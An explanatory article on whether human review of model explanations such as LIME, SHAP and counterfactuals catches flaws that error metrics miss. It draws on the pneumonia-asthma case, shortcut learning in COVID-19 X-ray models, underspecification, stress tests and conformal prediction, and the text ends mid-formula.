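# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of machine learning explanations: can people verify predictions better than error metrics alone?

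## What does it mean to check a prediction through its explanation?

A machine learning model is a program whose rule a computer has adjusted until its outputs match the answers in recorded cases well. Given a new case, the model returns a prediction, which may be a label, a number or a probability. Developers mostly judge models by measuring how often their predictions are wrong. In the 2010s several groups of researchers proposed a further check, in which a person looks at an explanation of the prediction and decides whether to trust it. Only experiments with people can settle whether this works, and these experiments are called human-in-the-loop evaluation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for any evaluation of explanations that involves people and measures how well the explanations help them reach their goals.

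### A model that flags high-risk patients

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reused one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It holds 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 features for each, e.g. age, heart rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and held out the other 4,352 as a test set. Because the test patients play no part in training, results on them give an estimate of how well a model will do on new patients.

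An error metric summarises how often or how far a model's predictions miss the recorded answers. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of right answers, but it would be a poor guide here because a model that predicted survival for every patient would be right about 89% of the time. Caruana and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their best model reached 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

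In that best model, having asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers in the 1990s had already found this pattern in a set of machine-learned rules, and it does exist in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatics the care that had produced their good outcomes. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the collected data but not in the setting where people will use the model. Testing the model doesn't reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that learning the pattern even improves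 a model's score on the test set.

The researchers chose logistic regression over neural networks that were more accurate but that nobody could interpret. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else like it the networks had learned.

### What the person sees

In this literature, an explanation is anything that conveys to a person why a model made a prediction. The most common kind is the feature attribution, which weights each part of the input by its contribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely known method that computes these weights by varying the input and recording how the output changes. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For images, the weights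 are shown as a heatmap that colours the regions that mattered most. In a photograph of a car, the heatmap might highlight the bodywork, or it might highlight the highway in the background, which would be a reason to doubt the model.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have altered the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) uses the example of a neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The network predicted below-average grades for one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. It would have predicted an average grade if the student had a grade average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4, and were white. Because this counterfactual includes a change of race, it is direct evidence that race affected the prediction. According to the paper,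 race may still have played a part even when a counterfactual leaves it out, since a counterfactual covers only some of what the prediction depends on.

An explanation by similar examples would show a doctor the past patients whose records most resemble the current patient's, and what happened to them. Written rationales are sentences in ordinary language, such as "high risk because of fever and rapid breathing".

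Some models are simple enough to read and need no separate explanation. The best pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant that sets the baseline risk, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a map for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Each term adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score, and each added point more than doubles the odds of dying. A doctor can look up the asthma term, see that it moves the score in the wrong direction, and delete or redraw it. She can also sort the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's score.

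### The claim

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) traces the demand for interpretable models to a mismatch between test-set performance and the real consequences of using a model. Explanations can help because, as Ribeiro and colleagues wrote, people usually have prior knowledge about the domain and can use it to accept or reject a prediction if they understand the reasoning behind it. The doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and she could not have learned that from the 14,199 records. Ribeiro and colleagues also described a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. Someone who looked only at the raw data and the predictions would be unlikely to notice this, but an explanation that listed the ID number among the reasons would make it obvious. They proposed using explanations alongside accuracy figures,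 not in place of them.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, worked out what the claim commits its supporters to. They write f for the true relation between cases and answers, g for the model, and z for the model's error, which is 1 wherever f and g disagree and 0 elsewhere. Existing methods compute explanations from g. An explanation can therefore improve a person's grasp of g, but z also depends on f, and whatever the person knows about f has to come from somewhere else. Chen and colleagues call that other source human intuition about the task. Without assumptions about it, they conclude, explanations cannot improve anyone's understanding of where the model errs. (They assume that g contains no further information with which it could have improved its own prediction.)

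In a yes-or-no task, a person who could always tell when the model is wrong could always give the right answer herself, by reversing the model's answer in those cases. So checking the model's answer cannot, in general, be easier than answering the question. An explanation may still help her notice a problem by reminding her of something relevant that she knows but would not have thought of unprompted. But her intuition may be mistaken, and then the explanation will mislead her.

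### Checking a model and checking a prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a model from trust in a prediction. In a model-level check, a person judges whether to trust the model as a whole when it is deployed. A hospital considering the pneumonia model makes this judgement once and can take its time over many cases. In a prediction-level check, a person judges whether one prediction is right, as the doctor on duty must for the patient in front of her. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining the individual prediction for the prediction-level check, and explaining a representative selection of predictions for the model-level check.

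Succeeding at one check does not mean succeeding at the other. A doctor who discovers the asthma term has good grounds not to use the model for admissions, but she has learned almost nothing about whether it is right about the next patient, who has never had asthma. Even with this flaw, the model has an AUC of 0.857, which means it ranks most pairs of patients correctly.

An explanation can also make a model seem reasonable when its prediction is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an image network on a photograph that contained an acoustic guitar. Its top prediction was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. They concluded that this gave more reason to trust the classifier, since it was not behaving unreasonably. That may be right, but the highlighted fretboard would not have helped a person who could not already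 tell the two instruments apart to see that the label was wrong.

Mucsányi and colleagues summarise an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants studied a classifier's outputs on sample images, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs on new ones. Several kinds of heatmap helped when the classifier used the background to help tell huskies from wolves. No method helped participants do better than the baseline on a set of photographs, half of which an otherwise good model had misclassified. This evidence is indirect because participants predicted the model's answers rather than judging whether those answers were correct.

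A prediction can also be correct even when the model's reason for it is bad, a distinction the early work did not always keep in view. In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labeled a quarter of a model's features untrustworthy, then counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, whether or not it was correct. But the pneumonia model may rate a young asthmatic as low-risk partly because of the asthma, and the patient may recover all the same. Someone who rejected that prediction would be right to object to the reasoning but wrong about the patient.

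### Faithful, plausible, and how people go wrong

Either check depends on the explanation being true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against conflating the two, using written rationales as its example. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing sentences, but they may not match the model's computation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that a faithful explanation need not be plausible either.

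A faithful but implausible explanation is arguably the most useful kind for someone looking for faults. "Asthma lowers the risk" was a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model's prediction, and its oddness revealed the problem. A more plausible explanation of the same prediction, one that mentioned only the patient's youth and normal temperature, would have hidden it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises this concern about language models, whose persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide spurious correlations. It also describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

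People can make two kinds of error when they check a model's predictions. Overreliance means accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. A person can avoid overreliance by rejecting every prediction, or underreliance by accepting every prediction, so an increase in trust doesn't by itself show that an explanation helped. Chen and colleagues describe the aim as getting people to trust a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. In the simulation with untrustworthy features, simulated users tended to either trust or distrust too many predictions when they used the methods compared with LIME.

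### The rival view

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to meet people's expectations for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as the more direct way to meet those expectations. Internal validation measures a model's error on patients from the same source as the training data, and external validation measures it on patients from elsewhere, such as another hospital. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) also recommends impact studies, which measure how using the model affects medical decisions.

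Its main objection to explanations is that readers can hardly avoid taking them as statements about causes. A doctor may then welcome an explanation because it confirms what she already believed, or dismiss a good model because the explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. *Explainable AI in healthcare* likewise argues that these methods describe how a model works and not the underlying biology, which limits their use for judging whether a model makes sense. The pneumonia case gives some support to this objection. In his 2022 slides, Caruana says the model, including its asthma pattern, is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment, so an insurer would have been wrong to reject it because of the asthma term.

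Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that models need thorough validation in any case, and that explanations can help by exposing clinically implausible models before an expensive trial begins. They concede that when a heatmap highlights a kidney in a single patient's scan, the doctor cannot know whether the model has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. They argue, but do not test, that health records are different because a feature such as glucose or body mass index has a plain meaning that a clinician can weigh. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) links explanation and validation more closely by proposing that researchers use what they find inside a model to predict where it will fail, then build tests for those failures.

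Supporters of explanations have to show that people who see them catch flawed models or wrong predictions that people given only the predictions and error metrics miss, without rejecting many sound ones. Reports that users like the explanations, or feel that they understand the model better, are not evidence of this.

Supporters of measurement have to show that a test can find a fault nobody has thought to look for. The asthma pattern is a difficult case for them because a test that exposed it would need pneumonia patients with asthma who had not received intensive care. As Caruana and colleagues observe, it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care to collect such data. Individual patients are also a difficulty, because an error rate describes a whole set of cases and does not show which future predictions will be wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues would answer that current explanations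 do not show this either.

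## What can a low test error hide, and can better metrics find it?

If the test cases are a random sample from the source that supplied the training cases, a model with a low test error will go wrong about as often on further cases from that source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a contract about the model's aggregate performance. The contract covers only the average over cases from that one source, and it assumes that the recorded answers are the ones worth predicting. A model can therefore have a low test error and still do badly on cases from another source, do badly on some kinds of cases from the same source, or predict the wrong thing.

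### Clues that will be missing in use

Data leakage means that the training and test data contain information that the model will not have when people use it. Careless splitting is one cause. If one X-ray of a patient goes into the training set and another into the test set, a model can score well by recognising the patient. In other cases the input itself carries a trace of the answer. D'Amour and colleagues recount the case of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which surrounded lesions that doctors already thought cancerous. The network was supposed to help doctors reach that judgement, so in use the ink would not be there yet. It was there in the test images, where a network that used it would score better than one that didn't. (Text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts by words in the message headers had much the same flaw.)

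Choosing the model with the lower test error can mean choosing the worse model. Suppose a developer compares two models on the same validation cases. Model A relies on a tag in the corner of the image that identifies the hospital, and the tag matches the label in 95% of cases because one hospital sends mostly sick patients. Model B relies on a clinical sign that matches the label in 90% of cases, so the developer picks A. At a new site, the tag matches the label only half the time, while the sign still matches in 90% of cases. A's accuracy therefore falls to 50%, and B's stays at 90%.

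More validation cases from the original source would only make the developer more confident in A, but cases from the new site would help. If they make up a share s of the validation set, A's accuracy is 95 − 45s per cent, which falls below B's 90 per cent once s exceeds one ninth.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation exists in the data whether or not a model uses it. A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on although it does not represent the intended clinical relation, and the model fails when the cue disappears or reverses. The hospital tag is a spurious correlation regardless of the model, but only model A uses it as a shortcut.

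Comparing scores would not have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, because every interpretable model had learned it, including the logistic regression that the 1990s team chose over the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that the team felt certain the networks had learned it too. The team gave up accuracy by choosing logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.77 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.86 for the networks. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for an AAAS talk, the team asked the project's doctors about the pattern. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data and explained why it occurred.

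Reading the 2015 model also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier and more aggressive care, but they left the question for further investigation. The model also assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Caruana warns in his slides that sudden jumps in risk at round numbers almost always come from human policy.

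The metric was also a poor match for the project's goal, which was to identify patients who could safely stay at home. The records showed who had died after the care that hospitals actually gave, and the AUC of 0.857 measures how well the model predicted those deaths. A better score on the same records would not have brought the model any closer to identifying who could safely stay at home.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which a hospital with a fixed admission threshold needs. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about 10% die. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it would stay the same if someone halved every predicted risk, although the hospital would then admit fewer people.

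### X-ray models that failed in other hospitals

Dataset shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The first models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays are a well-documented example. Many were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to see what they had learned. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

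Their first dataset followed the usual design, with 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. They built the second to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images that all came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The same research team had published both the positive and the negative collections. They kept all of each patient's images on the same side of the split. Then they trained a standard image network on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other.

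Both networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Guessing gives 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over chance, or somewhat more. DeGrave and colleagues had expected better results from the Spanish data but did not get them.

They also tested more ordinary explanations for the gap. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, transferred no better. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since images in journal figures are more likely to show visible disease. So they relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

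Heatmaps then suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges and the diaphragm. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half (log-odds of −13.86 to −0.01). For the positive image it fell from above 99.99% to about 98.8%, so the network would still have classified it as positive. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by as much, and only four raised the negative image's score by as much. A single pair of images is weak evidence of the typical size of the effect, but it shows that a side marker can substantially change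 a prediction.

An ordinary error metric, computed on data from elsewhere, revealed the failure here, and the heatmaps were then used to explain it. But the team also found cues that an external test would miss. Networks that could predict a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, at the original hospitals could also do so at new ones, and the position of the patient in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. An external test doesn't expose a shortcut that works in both places, so even 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate the networks' performance. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the people who read the heatmaps were researchers who already knew that the networks had failed.

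According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce a range of models from the same directions.

### Many models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues studied this randomness. The asthma pattern and the surgical ink are what they call structural failures, in which the wrong behaviour lowers error on the available data, so any model with the best possible score will show it. Underspecification is a separate problem, in which a training procedure could return many different models with about the same held-out error. Let R(f) be the expected error of a model f on the source of the training data, and let F* be the set of models for which R(f) is close to the lowest attainable. The procedure returns one member of F*, but the members may behave very differently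 on data from another source, and a test that measures only R(f) cannot distinguish them.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where N is the population, S is the number of people still susceptible, β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infection lasts. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Early data therefore fix the difference β − 1/D and nothing else. Take β = 0.5 with D = 5 days, or β = 0.35 with D = 20 days. Both give growth of 0.3 a day and fit the early counts equally well. Carried forward, the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 58%. More precise early counts would not separate them.

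Nobody can write down F* for a neural network, so the researchers sampled from it. They retrained the same network on the same data, changing little more than the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). They confirmed that the models scored about equally on the usual test set, then ran them on stress tests, which use inputs designed or selected to probe a particular behaviour. For genetic prediction, they used linear models and varied which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants each model took as input.

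| Task | Models compared | Usual test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 50 networks | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 language models | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
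| Scoring how similar two sentences are | 100 language models | Correlation with human scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | The same gender measure: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000 linear models | Similar error on British people | Errors on British and non-British people barely related (rank correlation 0.135) |
| Predicting kidney injury from hospital records | 15 networks | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision-recall score | Lower and more scattered scores after shifting the time of day and removing some blood tests |

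Small differences in the photograph networks' accuracy on ordinary images did not help predict which network would perform best on damaged ones. Two networks with the same overall accuracy gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary test images. The random seed determined the answer for those images, and a person who saw only one network's prediction could not tell that it had.

The medical imaging results are weaker. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual test set, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (287 images against 3,712; p = 0.007). Ten networks for skin conditions varied in accuracy within skin types, but the variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). One result at that level is weak evidence when four tests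 were run, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

Underspecification is in one respect the more hopeful diagnosis, because if F* contains models that behave well, a developer can select one without losing accuracy on the usual test. In a preliminary experiment, a version of the kidney model trained without time stamps scored as well as the original. Removing the asthma pattern, however, would lower test accuracy, because the pattern helps a model predict the test data.

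### Groups too small to move the average

Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong, except in a group that makes up 2% of patients, where it gets half wrong. Its overall error is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%. In a test set of 2,000 cases, that means 118 errors, compared with about 100 for a model with 5% error throughout. The standard error of an error rate near 5% on 2,000 cases is about half a percentage point, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. Counting errors separately for the group would reveal the problem, because the model gets 20 of its 40 patients wrong instead of the expected 2.

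A model's average error can also look low because the groups it handles badly are rare in the test set but common where the hospital intends to use it. If a group with a 50% error rate makes up 30% of patients at a new clinic, and the other patients have a 5% error rate, the average error there is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%, even though the error rate within each group is unchanged.

### Medical and foundation models since 2025

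The networks in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Much of medical imaging has since moved to foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. More data and larger networks have not removed the problem.

In pathology, a foundation model turns an image of tissue into a list of numbers, its features, and similar images should get similar features. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so images also differ by medical centre. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong and colleagues measured whether biology or medical centre had more influence on the features of ten such models. Their robustness index compares an image's near neighbours that have the same biology but come from another centre with those that have different biology but come from the same centre. An index above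 1 means that biology outweighs the centre, and only one of the ten models scored above 1, by a small margin. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, the errors were attributable to images of other classes from the same centre.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) adds that for all but one of the ten models, the medical centre could be predicted from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy. It also describes a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of 20 models was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better (a correlation of 0.692), but performance still dropped between centres after correcting for both staining and centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored images one by one and found that even when a model's features reflect biology more strongly than the centre for the typical image,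 the reverse is true for some images, which a pooled figure would not have shown.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a model whose features reveal the hospital does not necessarily rely on the hospital for its diagnoses. The same review cites an experiment in which Zhang adjusted one pathology model's features to hide the hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. So most of the disease signal, at least in that dataset, did not depend on the hospital's signature. De Jong's finding about the errors is better evidence that a model relies on the hospital. Removing the signature may also remove real information, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are.

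Experiments on other kinds of scan have broadly similar results. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that pretraining on images from several sites raised the AUC at an unseen site by about 0.095, whereas training a network to hide which site an image came from did not reliably help. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), which concerns brain MRI, cites brain-wave models whose features identify the source dataset perfectly.

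Models can score well above chance on medical exam questions that depend on an image, even when the image is removed. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, which should have made the questions easier if the model had any real grounds for its answers. Without the image, its score fell to 20%, which suggests that it had been relying on familiar combinations of question and options. Many of the questions are public, so the model may have memorised some of them, which would be leakage.

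With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, so the model was also using the image. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did modestly better than older ones, even under the stress tests. The exam score reflected both ability and guesswork, and a second measurement was needed to separate them.

### Tests on new cases and altered cases

Supporters of measurement can fairly cite most of these findings as evidence for their view. Researchers used metrics to find the flaws in both the X-ray networks and the pathology models, and nobody had to judge an explanation first. On this view, the remedy is to measure more things in more places.

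External validation is useful because it can expose a fault that nobody has guessed. The COVID-19 networks did badly on the other dataset, and the drop was clear before anyone had looked at a heatmap. A developer with data from several sites can do something similar during development by training on all but one site and testing on the one left out. The method needs labelled cases from a place where the shortcut fails. Testing the pneumonia model at another hospital that sends asthmatics straight to intensive care would have missed the fault, because the model's predictions for them would have looked correct there too.

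A developer can also test the data before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a detector can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and found none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The developer has to decide in advance which shortcuts to test for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* uses a set of statistical and AI tools to check for a wider range of problems, but a person still reviews a subset of the images at the end.

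D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test, which go beyond collecting new cases. A stratified test measures the error separately for each group. A shifted test measures the error on data that differ in a known way, such as pixelated photographs. A contrastive test changes one thing about a single case and checks whether the output changes as it should. Gu's removal of the image is close to a contrastive test.

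A contrastive test could have caught the asthma pattern without new patients. The tester would change the asthma entry to "yes" in the records of patients without asthma and see whether the predicted risk fell. This works on a neural network as well as on a readable model, but someone has to think of checking asthma. The 1990s team rejected the networks because they might have learned other patterns that the team had not thought of. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home.

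Running the test on all 46 features and listing whether each one raises or lowers the risk would probably have worked. But somebody with medical knowledge would then have had to read the list and decide which directions were wrong. A stress test used this way is very hard to distinguish from a feature attribution.

The experiments on underspecification suggest that stress tests have two further limits. Among models with the same ordinary score, success on one stress test was a poor predictor of success on another, so a model that has passed several may well fail the next. The results also apply only to the trained model that was tested, so a developer who retrains with a new seed has to test again.

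### Finding the groups where a model fails

Subgroup reporting applies the stratified test routinely. It would show the error for the 2% group from the earlier example in one line of a table, provided that the records identify the group's members and the test set contains enough of them. It can also reveal strengths: the original kidney model detected 55.8% of all episodes in advance, but 90.2% of those in which the patient went on to need dialysis. For some purposes, the second figure matters more.

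Automatic subgroup discovery aims to find where a model fails without a list of subgroups made in advance. A program searches the model's errors on labelled cases for shared features. It may look for simple rules over the recorded fields, such as "over 80 and admitted at night", or group similar cases and look for clusters with a high error rate. For example, Model A reads the hospital tag, and all 50 of its errors on the validation set are cases where the tag and the label disagree. A search that included the tag would find this pattern quickly, despite the model's excellent overall score, and the developer would learn about the shortcut without visiting the new site.

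The search has to guard against groups that look bad by chance. In a group of 40 patients with a true error rate of 5%, the chance of six or more errors is about 1.4%. A program that examines 1,000 such groups will therefore find, by chance alone, about 14 whose error rate appears to be at least three times the average. The usual safeguard is to check each suspect group on fresh cases, though these may be hard to find for a rare group.

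A more serious limit is that the method can't find faults that cause no errors in the recorded data. The pneumonia model predicted that most patients with asthma would survive, and most did, so a search for failing groups would have passed over them or counted them as a success.

### Flagging doubtful cases without a person

External tests and subgroup tables describe groups of patients. A doctor treating one patient can use the model's confidence score for that case. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refers the other cases to a person. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 35 of them in the 200 cases where it is least confident. If it refers those 200, it makes 15 errors in the remaining 800, an error rate of 1.9% instead of 5%. The developer can choose the threshold by weighing the errors avoided against the extra work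 for doctors.

Refusing to answer earns no credit under ordinary accuracy. In the test by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o, an older model, often refused to answer when the necessary image was missing. It scored 3.4%, far below chance, though refusing was arguably the best response.

Conformal prediction uses the model's probabilities to choose a set of answers, with a guarantee on how often the set includes the correct one. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that were not used in training, and gives each the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For a guarantee of at least 90%, she sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off q. With 999 cases, this is the 900th score. For each new patient, the method returns every answer to which the model gives a probability of at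 least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be returned. A patient for whom the model gives "pneumonia" 0.9 and "no pneumonia" 0.1 gets a single answer. A patient with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both, which marks the case as doubtful. If new patients come from the same source as the 999, the returned set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, although a poor one will return both answers more often.

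The guarantee is an average, like the error rate. If the returned set contains the correct answer for only half of the patients in the 2% group, and for 90.8% of everyone else, the overall figure is still 90%. A developer can calibrate separately for the group, but again must first know about it.

The condition about the source matters even more. Model A might assign a probability of 0.95 to whatever answer the hospital tag suggests, which would be perfectly calibrated at the original site. About 949 of the 999 scores would then be 0.05, so the cut-off would be 0.05 and the method would return a single answer for each patient. It would still do so at the new site, where half of those answers would be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues found a milder case in two of the eye-disease networks they trained. The two had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but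 clearly different calibration on a fifth, so at least one of them must have been miscalibrated there.

Comparing several models can catch some of what a single model's confidence misses. The developer trains the same network from different random seeds and treats disagreement among the resulting models as a warning. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging over such a group was effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs and lowering the confidence of predictions on them. Their own photograph networks show why, since pairs of them disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary test images of 113 kinds of object, but on 50.9% of a separate set that showed the same kinds in varied settings and arrangements. Disagreement can be measured for an individual patient without knowing the right answer or guessing what is wrong with the models. However, the models must have learned different things.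 For a pneumonia patient with asthma, the rule learner, the logistic regression and the 2015 model would all have lowered the predicted risk, so a doctor who compared them would have found them in agreement.

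## Does the explanation show what the model did?

A doctor can read the additive pneumonia model directly, but for a neural network a separate method must infer an explanation from the network's behaviour, and that explanation may be unfaithful. Suppose it gives fever as the main reason for a prediction that depended on a hospital tag. The doctor confirms that the patient has a fever and accepts the prediction, even though the fever played no part in it.

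### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for any model that a program can run repeatedly. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain its answer for one post, LIME takes five steps:

1. It lists the words in the post, each of which it can switch on or off. (For a photograph it uses patches of similar pixels, and greys out a patch to switch it off.)
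2. It makes a large number of altered copies, e.g. 5,000, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original post.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from a handful of words, with errors on similar copies counting for more. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

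In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

f is the classifier, x is the original post, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short because it is zero for up to K words and infinite beyond that. Solving this exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K words with the lasso, a standard method, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

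The newsgroup classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation for one of them listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people could use such explanations to choose between classifiers. That test makes sense only if the explanations are faithful to what the classifiers did.

The paper that introduced LIME describes two situations in which LIME's explanation would not show what the model did. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", it relies on the colour of the whole image, which no selection of patches can express. If the model's output varies in a very non-linear way even among close copies of the input, no linear model will fit it. LIME can at least detect a poor fit by comparing the simple model's output with the original model's on the altered copies. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023)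 turns this comparison into a score from 0 to 1, the share of nearby copies on which the two outputs match within a chosen tolerance.

### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as the sum of a base value and a weight for each feature. They listed three properties the weights should have. The weights and the base value should add up to the model's output (local accuracy). An absent feature should get a weight of zero (missingness). And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its weight should not fall (consistency). Only the Shapley values, which come from game theory, have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP.

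To calculate a Shapley value, start with no features and add them one at a time in a random order. Record how much the output changes when feature i joins, and average this change over all possible orders. The formula is

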